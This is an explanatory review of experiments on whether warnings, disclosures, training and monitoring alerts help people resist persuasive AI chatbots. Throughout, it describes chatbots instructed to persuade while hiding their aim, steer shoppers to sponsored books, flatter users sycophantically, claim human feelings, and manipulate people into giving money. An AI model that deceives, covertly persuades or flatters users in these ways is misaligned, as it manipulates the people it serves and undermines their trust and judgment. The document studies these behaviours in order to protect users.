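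Repeated attempts also caught more people. In the first month, 9.7% of the hospital employees clicked on a link, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Avoiding one trick didn't reliably predict whether someone would avoid the next. A chatbot can adapt to the reader in a way that emails can't, so people who have resisted an AI's first attempt have even less reason to assume that they will resist the tenth.

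### Recognising a scam and answering it anyway

Nolte and colleagues' experiment with a prize letter casts doubt on the assumption behind most fraud lessons that people who recognise a scam will stay away from it. They showed 701 Americans a letter announcing a $500,000 prize, which people could claim by ringing an "activation number" before a deadline. They told one group to concentrate on the exact details and the other to imagine describing the letter to friends or family in a sentence or two. They expected the second exercise to draw attention to the overall meaning of the offer and make people more cautious.

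Concentrating on the letter's details rather than summarising it made no significant difference to people's willingness to call. Average willingness on a 7-point scale was 3.78 in the details group and 3.51 in the summary group. Across both groups, 43% were inclined to call, although only 25% believed the letter was genuine. At least 18% of participants were therefore inclined to ring a number they thought belonged to a scammer.

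Some may have thought that a call could do no harm. People were more willing to call when they thought the risk was low and the benefit high, although this correlation doesn't show whether the judgment or the willingness came first. The psychologist Yaniv Hanoch, who worked on the study, told the Inspire Podcast that people fall for fraud mainly because they don't think they are the kind of person it happens to. They feel able to start a conversation because they expect nothing bad to come of it.

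A chatbot user can make the same mistake by recognising a sales pitch and deciding to hear it out of curiosity. Teaching that user to recognise the pitch would not be enough. They would also need to know that recognising persuasion doesn't make them immune to it.

### Showing people that they can be fooled

*Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* cites a survey in which 95.2% of victims of "It's me" fraud said that they had not expected anyone to scam them. In this type of fraud, a caller typically pretends to be a relative in trouble. The Japanese researchers also found that victims had been more confident than non-victims. However, victims described their earlier attitude after the fraud, so hindsight may have affected their answers.

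Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tried to correct people's belief that they are invulnerable to persuasion in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*. They taught students to distinguish ads featuring real experts from ads featuring people with no relevant expertise. In their first experiment, the lesson made the ads with real experts more persuasive and the others less persuasive, as selective resistance requires.

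In a later experiment, students also saw that they were vulnerable themselves. They rated how convincing they found an advertisement with a bogus expert. The lesson then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. These students resisted illegitimate advertisements better afterwards. Telling students that they were vulnerable did not work as well, probably because people can easily agree that people are gullible but make an exception for themselves, which is harder to do when their own answer is on the page.

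The training in the phishing study also appeared just after people had fallen for a trick, but it produced only a tiny benefit. The students had little to do besides the lesson, whereas a nurse who clicks on a fake email during a shift probably wants to close the page and get back to work. Showing people a mistake may help only if they stay long enough to learn how they could have spotted the trick.

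A demonstration that fools people can humiliate them. An article summarised by the Stanford Center on Longevity criticises calling victims "greedy" or "gullible", since anyone can be open to persuasion at some point. Ho and colleagues cite research in which phishing exercises increased stress and made employees feel less capable, although employees in other studies welcomed the exercises. Someone who feels stupid after a demonstration may hide the next mistake from relatives who could still help.

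People who feel at risk also need to know what to do about it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When awareness is not enough*, surveyed 765 Chinese university students. Those who were more aware of online scams reported taking more precautions, as did those who felt more able to deal with scams. But after the researchers controlled for susceptibility, students who were more aware were not more confident in their ability to deal with scams. A survey can't show causation, and confidence can be misplaced, but it makes sense to follow any demonstration of vulnerability with something practical people can do.

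An adviser can also talk about risky moments instead of gullible people, which can let listeners accept the warning without admitting to being fools. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* quotes researchers who want fraud research to move beyond fixed profiles of people "at risk" and study how circumstances create "exploitable moments". A daughter might tell her father that anyone could agree to a bad investment late at night after an hour of friendly conversation.

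### Which lessons carry over to AI

If a fraudster uses an AI to run an ordinary scam, the existing lessons apply almost unchanged. The AI may write better messages, but it still has to get money, a password or a login code from the victim. That request is the most useful part of the script to warn people about, because the fraudster can't leave it out. The rule "Hang up if a caller asks for your login code" would protect anyone who remembered it, however convincing the caller was.

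Burke and colleagues' five warning signs would be little use against an assistant that steers people towards a sponsor's product, such as a slightly worse pension fund, without promising huge returns or setting a deadline. The fund is real, and most of what the assistant says about it may be true. But the user still has to move money, so a rule tied to that action, such as comparing charges first, could work even when nothing in the conversation looks suspicious.

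Warning signs and rules about payments don't help when an AI is changing people's opinions, because there is no moment when they are asked for something. A person can come to support a policy simply over several pleasant conversations.

The findings about memory and attention don't depend on a script, so they should apply to all three cases. A single lesson will probably fade within months, and people who are busy or distracted may not think of it. A reminder shortly before an important decision therefore seems more sensible than a longer yearly course.

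Showing people that they are vulnerable might also help them resist persuasive AI. A teacher could ask people to rate a policy, let them discuss it with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for one side, and have them rate it again. The teacher would then reveal the instructions and privately show each person how far their rating had moved. To avoid teaching blanket distrust, the lesson would also need a conversation in which the chatbot corrected a real mistake and people were right to change their minds. None of the fraud studies tried this, and Sagarin and colleagues' students had to resist advertisements, not a chatbot that could reply to their objections.

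## When does a warning protect someone talking to an AI?

A warning is the easiest kind of resistance advice to give, because it takes seconds to read and a company can print one above every chat window. In 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the research on forewarning in two meta-analyses, *Forewarned and Forearmed?* *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites them for the idea that people resist more once they recognise that someone means to persuade them.

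An AI that answers back has many chances to weaken a warning, so warnings needed new tests in conversations with AI. In tests that several teams published in 2026, warnings about an AI's motives roughly halved its effect on political opinions, while warnings about sponsored products and flattery helped much less.

### A few sentences about motives

Orchinik and Rand warned people that AI systems can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced. They said that these systems sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have motives beyond giving accurate information, because someone can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate. The systems might then present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue".

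The researchers tested this wording in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Before and after the conversation, they answered questions on topics such as denser building in their own neighbourhood. They also chose whether $100 should go to a charity that campaigns against gentrification or to one that favours mixed-use development and zoning reform.

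In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with the model Grok 4.5. Some read only the general warning. Others also learned which side the AI would take. For example, the warning might say the AI had instructions to make them agree that the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties.

Every conversation lasted at least three exchanges. The AI argued against the person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

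The general warning reduced persuasion by 1.81 points in the housing experiment (plausible range 0.74 to 2.89). In the other experiment, it reduced persuasion by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance, and the version that named the AI's side reduced it by 3.50. Naming the side therefore didn't detectably reduce persuasion further, although groups of about 400 people were too small to rule out an extra reduction of a few points. People who already know that an AI may have a motive may not need to be told its side, because it becomes obvious after a message or two.

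Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1% (37% to 59%). Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could have been due to chance. They read this as a sign that the warnings did not spread general distrust. But their data would also fit a fall of two points, about as large as the average drop in persuasion.

### How a cut of half can be two points

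That average drop looks oddly small. The warnings reduced the shift by 2.06 points on average, while people who read no warning moved by 8.42 points, so the reduction was about a quarter, not a half.

The two averages give different weights to the experiments, so dividing one by the other is misleading. Suppose that a warning halves persuasion in both of these invented studies:

| Invented study | Shift without a warning | Shift with a warning | Reduction in points | Reduction in per cent |
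|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Small | 12 | 6 | 6 | 50% |

A warning might halve persuasion in both a large study and a small one, yet a meta-analysis could make it look less effective. Meta-analyses give precise results more weight. If the large study counts nine times as much as the small one, the average reduction is 2.4 points. But when results differ widely between studies, the usual method weights them more evenly, so the average shift without a warning might be 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a reduction of 30% instead of the true 50%.

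Something similar probably happened here. The housing experiment was larger and had the smaller reduction. The shift among unwarned people also varied so much between topics that its average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 16.3 points. Orchinik and Rand avoided the problem by calculating a percentage for each combination of topic, strategy and warning, then averaging the 32 results.

Their method could make the warning look somewhat better than it is. Thirty of the 32 percentages come from the second experiment, where each group had only about 27 people per topic. If the unwarned people on one topic happened to shift unusually far, the warning would seem to have removed a larger share of the shift, and that topic would also count for more in the average.

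Another feature of the design may instead have made the warning look less effective than it was. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Since the AI always argued against strong views, some of this drift counted as persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it. The warning may therefore have removed more than half of the real persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, because the drift affected both groups.

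For practical purposes, the reduction in points is easier to trust than the percentage. If an AI would have moved someone from 40 to 48 on a policy, they might move only to 45 or 46 after reading the warning.

### Showing people the instructions

European law requires a much weaker warning. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment that Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr ran in the week before the rule took effect to test whether this knowledge helps.

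They recruited 1,500 British adults and assigned each of them one of 60 policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found AI to be especially persuasive. Everyone then talked with the same chatbot, which was supposedly working for a campaign supporting the policy. It used the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the earlier research, including an order not to reveal its goal. The chatbot was not given the warning each person had seen, so it could not adjust its approach accordingly.

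A third of the participants saw no label. Another third had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that identified the chatbot as an AI, and a banner repeated the message throughout the conversation. The remaining third saw the same card with the added sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Their card also included the name of the policy, the chatbot's exact instructions, and an explanation that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions and was instructed to hide its aim.

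People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the policy, and people who saw the AI label moved 13.1. The difference was close to zero, and the label could have reduced persuasion by about two points at most. People who saw the instructions moved 6.3 points, roughly half as far, and the estimated effect of the instructions was to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies.

The AI label failed because people learned nothing new from it. Nearly everyone recognised the chatbot as an AI without a label, and 29.5% of the group with no label mistakenly remembered seeing one. People had not overlooked the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it.

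People who saw the instructions argued back more. On a 7-point scale, they rated how much they had looked for flaws and thought of objections 0.49 points higher than people who saw only the AI label did. In the chats, 15.5% of them used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of people with no label. Anger rose by 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, but the increase was not statistically significant, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group.

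People who knew the instructions did not resist by ending the chat early. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, 3.4 compared with 3.0. Outside an experiment, some would presumably have closed the window as soon as they read the card.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to hide that aim together, so their experiment can't show which part mattered. About a fifth of the people who saw the full card could not recall it correctly. In an exploratory analysis, the estimated reduction was 8.6 points among people the disclosure reached and 6.7 among everyone assigned to see it.

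The disclosure also made people less accepting of the campaign's methods and more in favour of penalties against it. That seems fair for a campaign with a hidden aim, but people might judge a health service just as harshly for openly using a chatbot to encourage vaccination. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this trade-off. They still suggest borrowing from the European rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisers to name their sponsors. They add that such disclosures would have to be binding and open to inspection, because a company could otherwise lie about its chatbot's instructions.

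### Sponsored books

Disclosure protected shoppers much less. In the experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a real catalogue and chose one book to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others talked with a chatbot powered by one of five leading models.

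The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book, which would happen about 20% of the time by chance, and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
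| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a briefing and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and each promoted book carried a label. Even so, 55.5% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% without the briefing and labels, and that difference could have been due to chance.

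The experiment was also precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one on political opinions. Active persuasion led people to choose sponsored books about 41 percentage points more often than chance, so halving its effect would have meant a fall of about 20 points. Judging by the reported margins of error, the real fall was probably no more than about 12 points.

Hiding the sales pitch made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would by chance, and hardly anyone could tell which books it had promoted. A company that wants to avoid complaints might hide the pitch even though doing so makes it less persuasive.

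After choosing, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Roughly a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups that had faced active persuasion, including the one that had seen the labels from the start.

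So most people who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship. The failure of the labels is less alarming because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random. Those books were no worse on average than the rest, so a label gave shoppers little reason to reject one they liked the sound of. The experiment shows that labels do not stop an AI from redirecting purchases. It does not show that they would fail if the sponsored product were overpriced or unsuitable, or if the buyer had far more to lose, as when choosing a pension fund rather than a free novel.

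### Warnings about flattery

A sycophantic AI takes the user's side, whichever side that is, rather than promoting a product or policy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives, such as having left someone out or interfered in someone else's business. Each person exchanged eight messages with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

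One group saw no label, and another saw a banner that identified the chatbot as an AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group's banner included that warning and mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

Identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). The warnings did not detectably change how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

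Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels change how people see an AI without changing its influence, and may therefore give a false sense of protection. Their evidence for that contrast is weaker than their paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Neither drop is statistically significant, but both are only slightly smaller than the significant drop of 0.11 in perceived objectivity from the same warnings. The team had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the plausible range for the effect on people's belief that they were right extends to about 0.20, so a small benefit is still possible but a large one is not.

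Everyone in the experiment also talked with a sycophantic chatbot. No group received balanced advice for comparison, so the experiment couldn't show how much the sycophancy influenced people, or how much of that influence a warning could have removed. It probably had some influence, because an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that sycophantic advice makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

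Warnings about sycophancy also seem to have failed in political conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026), *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, in which warning labels did not stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident.

If people did ignore a sycophantic AI, they might also lose useful information. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a model that measurably flattered its users. Talking to it still moved people's choices away from their initial leanings on average, and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the shift away from initial leanings. The information in its replies apparently did more good than the flattery did harm, at least for those decisions. Ideally, a warning would help people discount the praise and keep the information,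 but a banner about the AI's tendency to agree with them when they are wrong includes no guidance on how to do that.

### Distrusting an AI without resisting it

Trust and influence did not always change together in these trials. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced the AI's influence with no detectable loss of trust, while the warnings about flattery reduced trust with no detectable loss of influence. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the chatbot's instructions, people felt colder towards it and also resisted it more.

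A survey about trust is therefore a poor way to judge a warning. A company could test a new banner, find that customers have become more sceptical, and wrongly conclude that they are safer. Stable trust is equally weak evidence that a warning does no harm, because people might reject an AI's accurate arguments on one subject while saying they trust AI as much as ever.

People are also bad at telling how far an AI has moved them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) examined spoken conversations in which an AI either took a side or stayed neutral. Flattery made people feel that the AI shared their views, especially when it was arguing for a position. Ratings of how persuasive the AI was did not track changes in people's opinions. A person may therefore feel that an AI is on their side while it is trying to change their mind.

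Some people notice an AI's flattery and don't mind it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which some users became more sceptical after noticing an AI's constant agreement, while others accepted or even welcomed it. One person described the AI as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". A warning tells such people something they already know and have decided to tolerate.

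### Why some warnings worked

Whether the warning reveals a motive explains part of the pattern. People who learned only that a chatbot was an AI resisted no better, either in the political experiment or in the one about personal conflicts. People who learned that it might be trying to persuade them did. The ineffective general note in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment fits as well, because it described bias as an accident and not a motive. (Their political warnings did reduce persuasion, though what they blocked was an accurate correction.)

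But the shoppers knew the motive and it hardly helped them. A stated motive may therefore be necessary, but it isn't enough.

People also seem to need a reason to argue with the AI. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI usually attacked what a person already believed, so the warning encouraged people to argue back, which they were already inclined to do. A sycophantic AI tells people that they behaved well, and few people look for flaws in that. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and their warnings didn't change that feeling. They also point out that people readily accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

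One result counts against this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that revealing the chatbot's instructions made people who already supported the policy it promoted argue back any less than it did opponents. Agreement alone may therefore not stop a warning from working. It may matter more that the flattering AI agreed with people about themselves. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared the same warning on an AI that supports a user's political opinion, one that opposes it and one that defends the user's behaviour.

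Warnings may also protect people's opinions better than their purchases. A voter who hears a one-sided case can answer it with what they already know, or simply not change their mind. A shopper who wants a new novel sees only the books the chatbot shows, and can know the selection is biased without knowing what else is in the catalogue. To resist, the shopper would have had to search more for a doubtful gain. Only one of these trials involved shopping, however, and it used a small free gift.

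The warnings may also have worked less well than the two successful trials suggest. Those trials relied mainly on asking people to rate their opinion a second time. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion can easily guess what the researchers are looking for, and might keep their answer the same to please them or to avoid looking gullible. The shoppers, by contrast, were choosing a book they would really receive.

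Participants' wish to please the researchers can't explain everything. People who knew the chatbot's instructions disagreed with it more often during the conversation, before anyone asked for their final opinion. If participants were eager to please, the warnings about flattery should also have had a clear effect, because "even when you are wrong" strongly hints at the expected answer. The $100 donation in Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment was a choice with consequences, but they combined it with four ratings, so their overall figure doesn't show whether the warning changed where people sent the money. A better test would measure what people do some weeks later, when they have no researcher to please.

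Most plausibly, the warnings had a real effect on opinions, but some of the measured reduction, nobody knows how much, reflects how people wanted to appear.

### A perfect reasoner who knows about the flattery

Carelessness might explain these failures, so Chandra and colleagues tested whether better reasoning would help by building a mathematical model of a user who never makes a mistake in logic. They were studying "delusional spirals", in which people become certain of wild ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a great mathematical discovery. Both men began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling.

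The user in the model wants to know whether a statement is true, for example that vaccines are safe. The statement is true, but she starts out only 50% sure of it. In each round she gives an opinion, and the chance that she picks a side equals her confidence in it. For example, if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece points towards the truth with a probability of 3/5 and otherwise towards the falsehood.

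An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just gave, and may invent it. π is the share of replies that are sycophantic.

A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial updates her belief by a simple rule. A report in favour of the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each such report multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each report in favour of the truth divides them by 1.5:

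odds of the falsehood = 1.5ⁿ

Here n is the number of reports for the falsehood minus the number for the truth. When n is 1, she is 60% sure of the falsehood, and when n is 2, she is 69% sure. When n reaches 12, the odds are about 130 to 1, so she is more than 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral because they assume that someone so certain might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

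An impartial chatbot supports the falsehood in only 40% of its reports, so the user nearly always ends up believing the truth. But if she voices the false view, a sycophantic reply supports it, which makes her more confident and more likely to voice it again. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy (π). Even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users became certain of the falsehood.

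Banning invented evidence helps, but it doesn't stop the loop. When the user voices the false view, a truthful flatterer can still support her if at least one of its two pieces of evidence points that way, because it can leave out the other. The chance of this is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with 40% for a chatbot that picks a piece at random.

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often this one chooses them that way (π). She first treats every value of π as equally likely, then revises both her belief about vaccines and her estimate of π in each round. If the replies agree with her suspiciously often, she gives them less weight.

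The warning made spirals much rarer at every level of flattery. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that the user stopped relying on the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements showing that roughly 50% to 70% of real models' replies are sycophantic, which is near the point where a perfect reasoner would begin to notice the flattery.

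A flattering chatbot that stated only true facts misled the warned user more often than one that made things up. The researchers think this is because selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. A chatbot that always confirms the user's view is soon recognizable as a flatterer, whereas one limited to real evidence sometimes has to disagree with her, which makes it look honest. Advising people to check whether an AI's facts are true would not help them detect this kind of flattery.

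Someone can know a persuader's strategy and still be misled. Economists have studied a similar case, called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor chooses what to investigate. The prosecutor can increase the number of convictions even if the judge understands exactly what the prosecutor is doing, because the judge has to decide using only the evidence the prosecutor chose to look for.

But the remaining danger in the model is small, because a user who reasons perfectly and understands the chatbot's strategy can't often be 99% sure of something false. The rules of probability limit this to about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues rightly stress that small risks matter when a product has a billion users. But the warning removed most of the danger in their model, so the model doesn't explain why real warnings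 about flattery achieved so little. For a warning to work that well, people would have to remember it at every reply and keep adjusting how much that reply should count, as the perfect reasoner does. A person upset about a quarrel is unlikely to do that for eight messages, let alone a hundred.

The model also leaves out much of a real user's life. Its simulated user gets information only from the chatbot, never gets bored, and never hears a friend's opinion. The model shows that people can fall into a spiral without being stupid or lazy, but it can't be used to estimate how many will.

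### What an adviser cannot reveal

Most advisers can't give the most informative warning in these trials. A regulator could force a company to publish its chatbot's instructions, but a teacher, a consumer group or a relative can't see them, and the company could change them overnight. An adviser who claimed to know what a particular chatbot had been instructed to do would often be guessing, and a wrong guess would make people suspicious of the wrong replies.

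Orchinik and Rand's general warning doesn't have this problem. Anyone could pass it on, because it contained nothing specific to the chatbot, and adding the direction of the AI's persuasion made no detectable difference. An adviser may also know some public facts, such as that a shopping assistant earns money from the products it recommends. But the experiment with books gives little reason to expect that sharing such facts will change what people buy when the recommended product looks just as good as the others.

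Even the general warning had an advantage in the experiments, because people read it just before the conversation. In ordinary life, advice from a relative or a school might come months earlier, and the fraud research suggests that few people would think of it at the right moment. A permanent banner avoids that delay, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect people to get used to it and stop noticing it.

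The warning was also correct every time, because everyone who read it then talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. Most everyday conversations with an assistant involve no hidden attempt to persuade, so the same warning would usually be a false alarm. None of these trials gave the warning to people whose chatbot was balanced or was correcting a mistake. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings can protect people from manipulative AI while preserving the benefits of accurate AI. So far, the evidence shows that a short warning about motives can make people harder to persuade, but not that it makes them better at deciding when to be persuaded.

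## Can training or alerts during the conversation do more?

A warning leaves people to work out how to act on it. Training can give them practice before they meet a persuasive AI, and monitoring software can alert them when the AI tries to persuade them. But people forget training, as the studies of inoculation and fraud found, and an alert helps only while the software is running.

### Playing the part of a language model

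*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic. Participants play the role of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and go through a simplified version of its training.

In the first stage, the player continues a text by choosing the next word from several options, each shown with its probability. A good choice lowers the "loss", a score for how wrong the model is. Next, the player imitates sample answers, some of them misleading. One sample suggests that New York was once considered the capital of the United States, and the player has to name New York as the capital to score well. This shows how a model learns errors from its examples. In the last stage, the player chooses whichever of two replies a reward model ranks higher, and discovers that training can favour persuasive replies tailored to the user.

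The experiment, which the team registered in advance, paired each of two kinds of preparation with each of three persuasion tasks. Of the 274 American adults, 141 played LLMimic and 133 watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children. Another had instructions to manipulate people into handing over money for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted certain "featured" hotels. Participants knew that all the money was imaginary.

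| Task | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to the charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Giving money for no stated cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Choosing a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All tasks together | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The overall reduction was barely statistically significant, and none of the three individual reductions was significant. The combined figures also slightly overstate the tutorial's effect, because more of the players who took it happened to get the chatbot that few people paid. With the same mix of tasks in both groups, the difference would be about nine percentage points instead of eleven.

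Fewer people gave to the charity too, so the tutorial may have made people more resistant in general. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also see signs of better judgment. Among people who paid, LLMimic players gave more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43, compared with $61). But the figures for the manipulative chatbot come from only 11 people in each group. The hotel task doesn't show whether judgment improved, because the featured hotels were about as good as the others.

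It's also unclear why the tutorial worked. Players rated their knowledge of AI higher than the video group did (55.2 compared with 51.4 out of 70), but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Players did not feel significantly better able to notice or prevent an AI's influence on their decisions. The tutorial may have worked partly as a warning, since all three stages included examples of AI persuasion or manipulation. In that case, the role-play may have added little. Everyone used the chatbot soon after the lesson, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

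### Reading about AI and practising with it

A shorter lesson did worse in Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. In the study, 19 Estonian students in their last year of school spent about four minutes on a text about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. Another 17 read only a brief introduction. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

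| What students read | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| Full lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% |

The small drop in accepting wrong answers could have been due to chance, but the larger drop in accepting correct ones was statistically significant. Applying the earlier discernment formula to these averages gives a d′ of about 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it. The exact values mean little with only 36 students, but they give no sign that the lesson improved students' judgment.

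Students who took longer over recommendations rejected more of them, whether the recommendations were correct or wrong. This is only a correlation, but it's a reason to doubt that telling people to slow down will, by itself, make them better judges of an AI's answers.

The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. In both, people accepted less of what an AI told them after a lesson. Fan and colleagues mostly counted this as a success because their chatbots were trying to persuade people, whereas Puppart and Aru also counted the correct answers that students rejected. People can refuse to be persuaded without knowing anything about the subject, but to tell a right answer from a wrong one they have to solve at least part of the puzzle, and a text about ChatGPT doesn't teach them how.

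Practice may help with that. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils predicted whether a question would get a good answer from a chatbot, judged the answer, and revised the question if necessary. Two days later they did science exercises with a chatbot, using suggested questions that sometimes left out necessary information. After using an incomplete question, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for other pupils. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and scored slightly higher on the exercises (11.4 compared with 10.3 out of 20).

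School timetables decided which classes got the workshop, so among the 116 pupils analysed, those who attended may have differed from the others to begin with. The chatbot also had no hidden aim. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that lessons in AI literacy and prompt writing made a sycophantic chatbot copy users' mistakes less often, but did not stop it from doing so.

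### An alert from a separate system

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead helps users during the conversation. It puts an animated dog beside the chat window. After each reply, the software sends the latest exchange to a classifier, a second AI model that sorts text into categories. The classifier's instructions define five manipulative tactics: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user never raised, and encouraging harmful choices.

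If the exchange seems to match one of these, the user sees a message with the name of the suspected tactic and a question about the reply. The reply stays unchanged. Because the classifier is separate, an independent organisation without the chatbot company's interest in making a sale could run it.

The team tested the system on 150 Americans, 30 in each of five groups. Participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to use one of the tactics in 10 of its 28 replies. After each of these replies, participants could choose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any reply they thought was manipulative.

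| Help | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the simple alert had a statistically significant effect on how often people followed the chatbot. The benefit was clearest when people chose between two real hotels and the chatbot warmly recommended the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the simple alert.

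Groups of 30 are too small to rank the other kinds of help. Both briefings came fairly close to statistical significance, and the difference between the two kinds of alert could have been due to chance. A larger trial might find that briefings do work, or that the simple alert works less well than it did here. The trip was also imaginary, so participants faced no real consequences for choosing a bad hotel.

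Following the chatbot less often wasn't always an improvement, because some steered choices were about whether to accept a suggestion that came with a compliment, and the suggestion itself might have been good. The researchers measured only the steered choices, so their results can't show whether the alerts also discouraged people from accepting ordinary suggestions.

### Resisting without recognising

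Of all participants, 80% flagged none of the manipulative replies. Those who got the simple alert flagged hardly more than those with no help, and did not report noticing more manipulation afterwards. They apparently resisted manipulation better without recognising more of it. In the fraud research, some people had the opposite problem and were willing to ring a number they believed belonged to a scammer.

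In other results too, recognising manipulation did not reliably lead to resisting it. People flagged the chatbot's claims to human feelings or memories more often than any other tactic, yet followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. Participants who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more replies, but were about as likely as others to follow the chatbot. A good score in a quiz about manipulation is therefore weak evidence that someone will resist it.

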